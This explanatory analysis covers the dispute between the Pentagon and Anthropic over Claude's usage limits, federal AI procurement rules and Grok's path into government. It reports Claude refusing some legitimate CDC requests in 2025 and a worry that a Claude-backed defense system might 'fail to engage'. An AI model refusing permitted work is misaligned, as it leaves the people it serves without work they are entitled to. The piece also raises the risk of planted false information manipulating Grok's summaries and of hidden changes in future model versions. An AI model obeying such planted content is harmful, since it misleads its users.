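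One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence of Claude's quality, because the official blamed the difference on the government platform, which had no API access and did not allow agents.

### Command and the right to refuse

The Pentagon argues that command of the armed forces belongs to elected leaders and their appointees because they, unlike a private company, answer for military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company can criticise the government and decline its business, but that an essential supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. During an attack, such a call could take longer than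 the time available to decide.

Disagreement over what a restriction means creates a similar problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon took the question as a challenge. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection, but a commander who hears such a question might still wonder whether the company will object next time. Katsas accepted a version of this worry, writing that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" if Anthropic trained the model to enforce its contract.

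Anthropic's case is partly technical. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and legal permission does not change that. An aircraft maker could likewise reasonably refuse to certify a plane for a manoeuvre that might destroy it, even if the air force could lawfully attempt it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about a person, but it used to lack the staff to combine millions of them.

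The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation was unfounded. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it could not access or alter a deployed model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before approving it. The Pentagon then argued that a future version might contain a hidden change. That risk is harder to rule out, but the government acknowledged that it applies to every lab.

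Models sometimes refuse legitimate government work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The episode supports the Pentagon's point that restrictions built into a model can obstruct an agency, but it also shows that a lab can relax a safeguard for one customer without removing it for everyone.

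The Pentagon should be able to reject a supplier whose terms it considers unworkable, and Anthropic should be able to turn down a sale. Forcing unrelated companies to choose between the two is harder to justify, and the government's lawyers did not defend that part of Hegseth's announcement in court.

### Safety conditions in federal procurement

Federal agencies set conditions on AI suppliers. Before agencies could use Claude for sensitive work, Anthropic had to pass security reviews, including a high-level authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The Pentagon also tests each new model before deployment, which is a real safety condition. But these requirements protect only the government's own use, because a lab that fails a review can still sell the same model to everyone else.

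The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The first requires agencies to test AI before using it in "high-impact" decisions, such as those about benefits or medical care, to assess its effects, and to keep people in charge. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. The second applies these requirements to contracts. Under it, agencies should also avoid lock-in, and suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without permission.

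These rules could make an agency harder to satisfy, but they mostly govern what the agency does with a model. A lab could meet them by providing documents and letting officials run tests, without lab-wide changes. They also exempt national security systems, so they did not determine what Claude could do on the Pentagon's classified networks.

In December 2025, OMB added contract requirements under Trump's order against "woke AI". Language models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and suppliers must provide basic information about how a model works and what uses they permit. The truthfulness rule could improve safety if agencies used it to reject models that invent medical advice. But the order mainly targeted political bias, and a lab might comply by giving the government a separate version of its model.

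The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, proposed a clause in March 2026 that would have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies. The draft gave the government a licence to use AI for any lawful purpose and barred systems from refusing work because of their suppliers' policies, which could have removed a lab's power to refuse a dangerous use. It also included protections for government data and a duty to report security incidents.

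GSA had already suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, on 27 February. Only six months earlier, it had agreed to make Claude available across the government. GSA acted on the president's order, not because Claude had failed a safety test.

Congress could attach its own conditions. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill that would cover incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Such reports could also help other customers if the government shared what it learned.

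### Grok's route into government

Agencies had an obvious opportunity to demand better safeguards from xAI after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. GSA then dropped xAI from a planned set of government AI deals, according to Wired. But less than a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Wired later reported that the White House had told GSA to bring Grok back, and in September GSA announced that each agency could buy 18 months of access for 42 cents.

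No public account describes GSA telling xAI what to fix and refusing to sign until xAI fixed it. Such a demand could have made GSA's hesitation a safety condition. By contrast, Microsoft put Grok 4 through a month of safety work before selling it widely. GSA may have asked for private assurances or run its own tests, but the reports suggest that the White House, not a change in the model, ended the delay.

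The Pentagon also went ahead with Grok despite the sexualised images of January 2026. That month, while Apple was threatening to remove Grok from the App Store, Hegseth announced that Grok would be added to the military's networks. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that GSA's head, Ed Forst, had warned the White House about Grok's safety, and that some of his staff considered it too easy to manipulate. Grok was added to GenAI.mil at the end of August.

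Image abuse on a public social network is a poor guide to how a model will behave when summarising military documents, so the Pentagon could reasonably have judged Grok suitable for some work. But if GSA's staff were right that Grok could be manipulated, an enemy could distort its summaries by planting false information in the material it reads. The Pentagon may have tested for this, but it has not published results showing whether Grok met a higher standard than xAI's ordinary customers receive.

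### What several suppliers changed

The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, so its leverage failed by the narrow definition. The Pentagon still got most of what it wanted, because other labs supplied models on the terms Anthropic had rejected. Hegseth relied on this when he mentioned his other vendors in the February meeting. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same limits, he would have had to accept them, do without a frontier model, or try to compel a lab by law.

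Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but their companies signed contracts with the Pentagon. Each lab had an incentive to sign even if its leaders agreed with Anthropic's limits. A lab that refused alone would lose the business and probably not prevent the use it objected to, since another lab would take the contract.

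A buyer that asks for stricter safeguards has the same problem. Suppose GSA had refused to sell Grok to civilian agencies until outside experts approved it. xAI would have lost some government sales but kept its Pentagon contract, and other customers could have used Grok without waiting for the experts. To make xAI hold the model back from everyone, GSA would have needed other large buyers to refuse it too, starting with the Pentagon.
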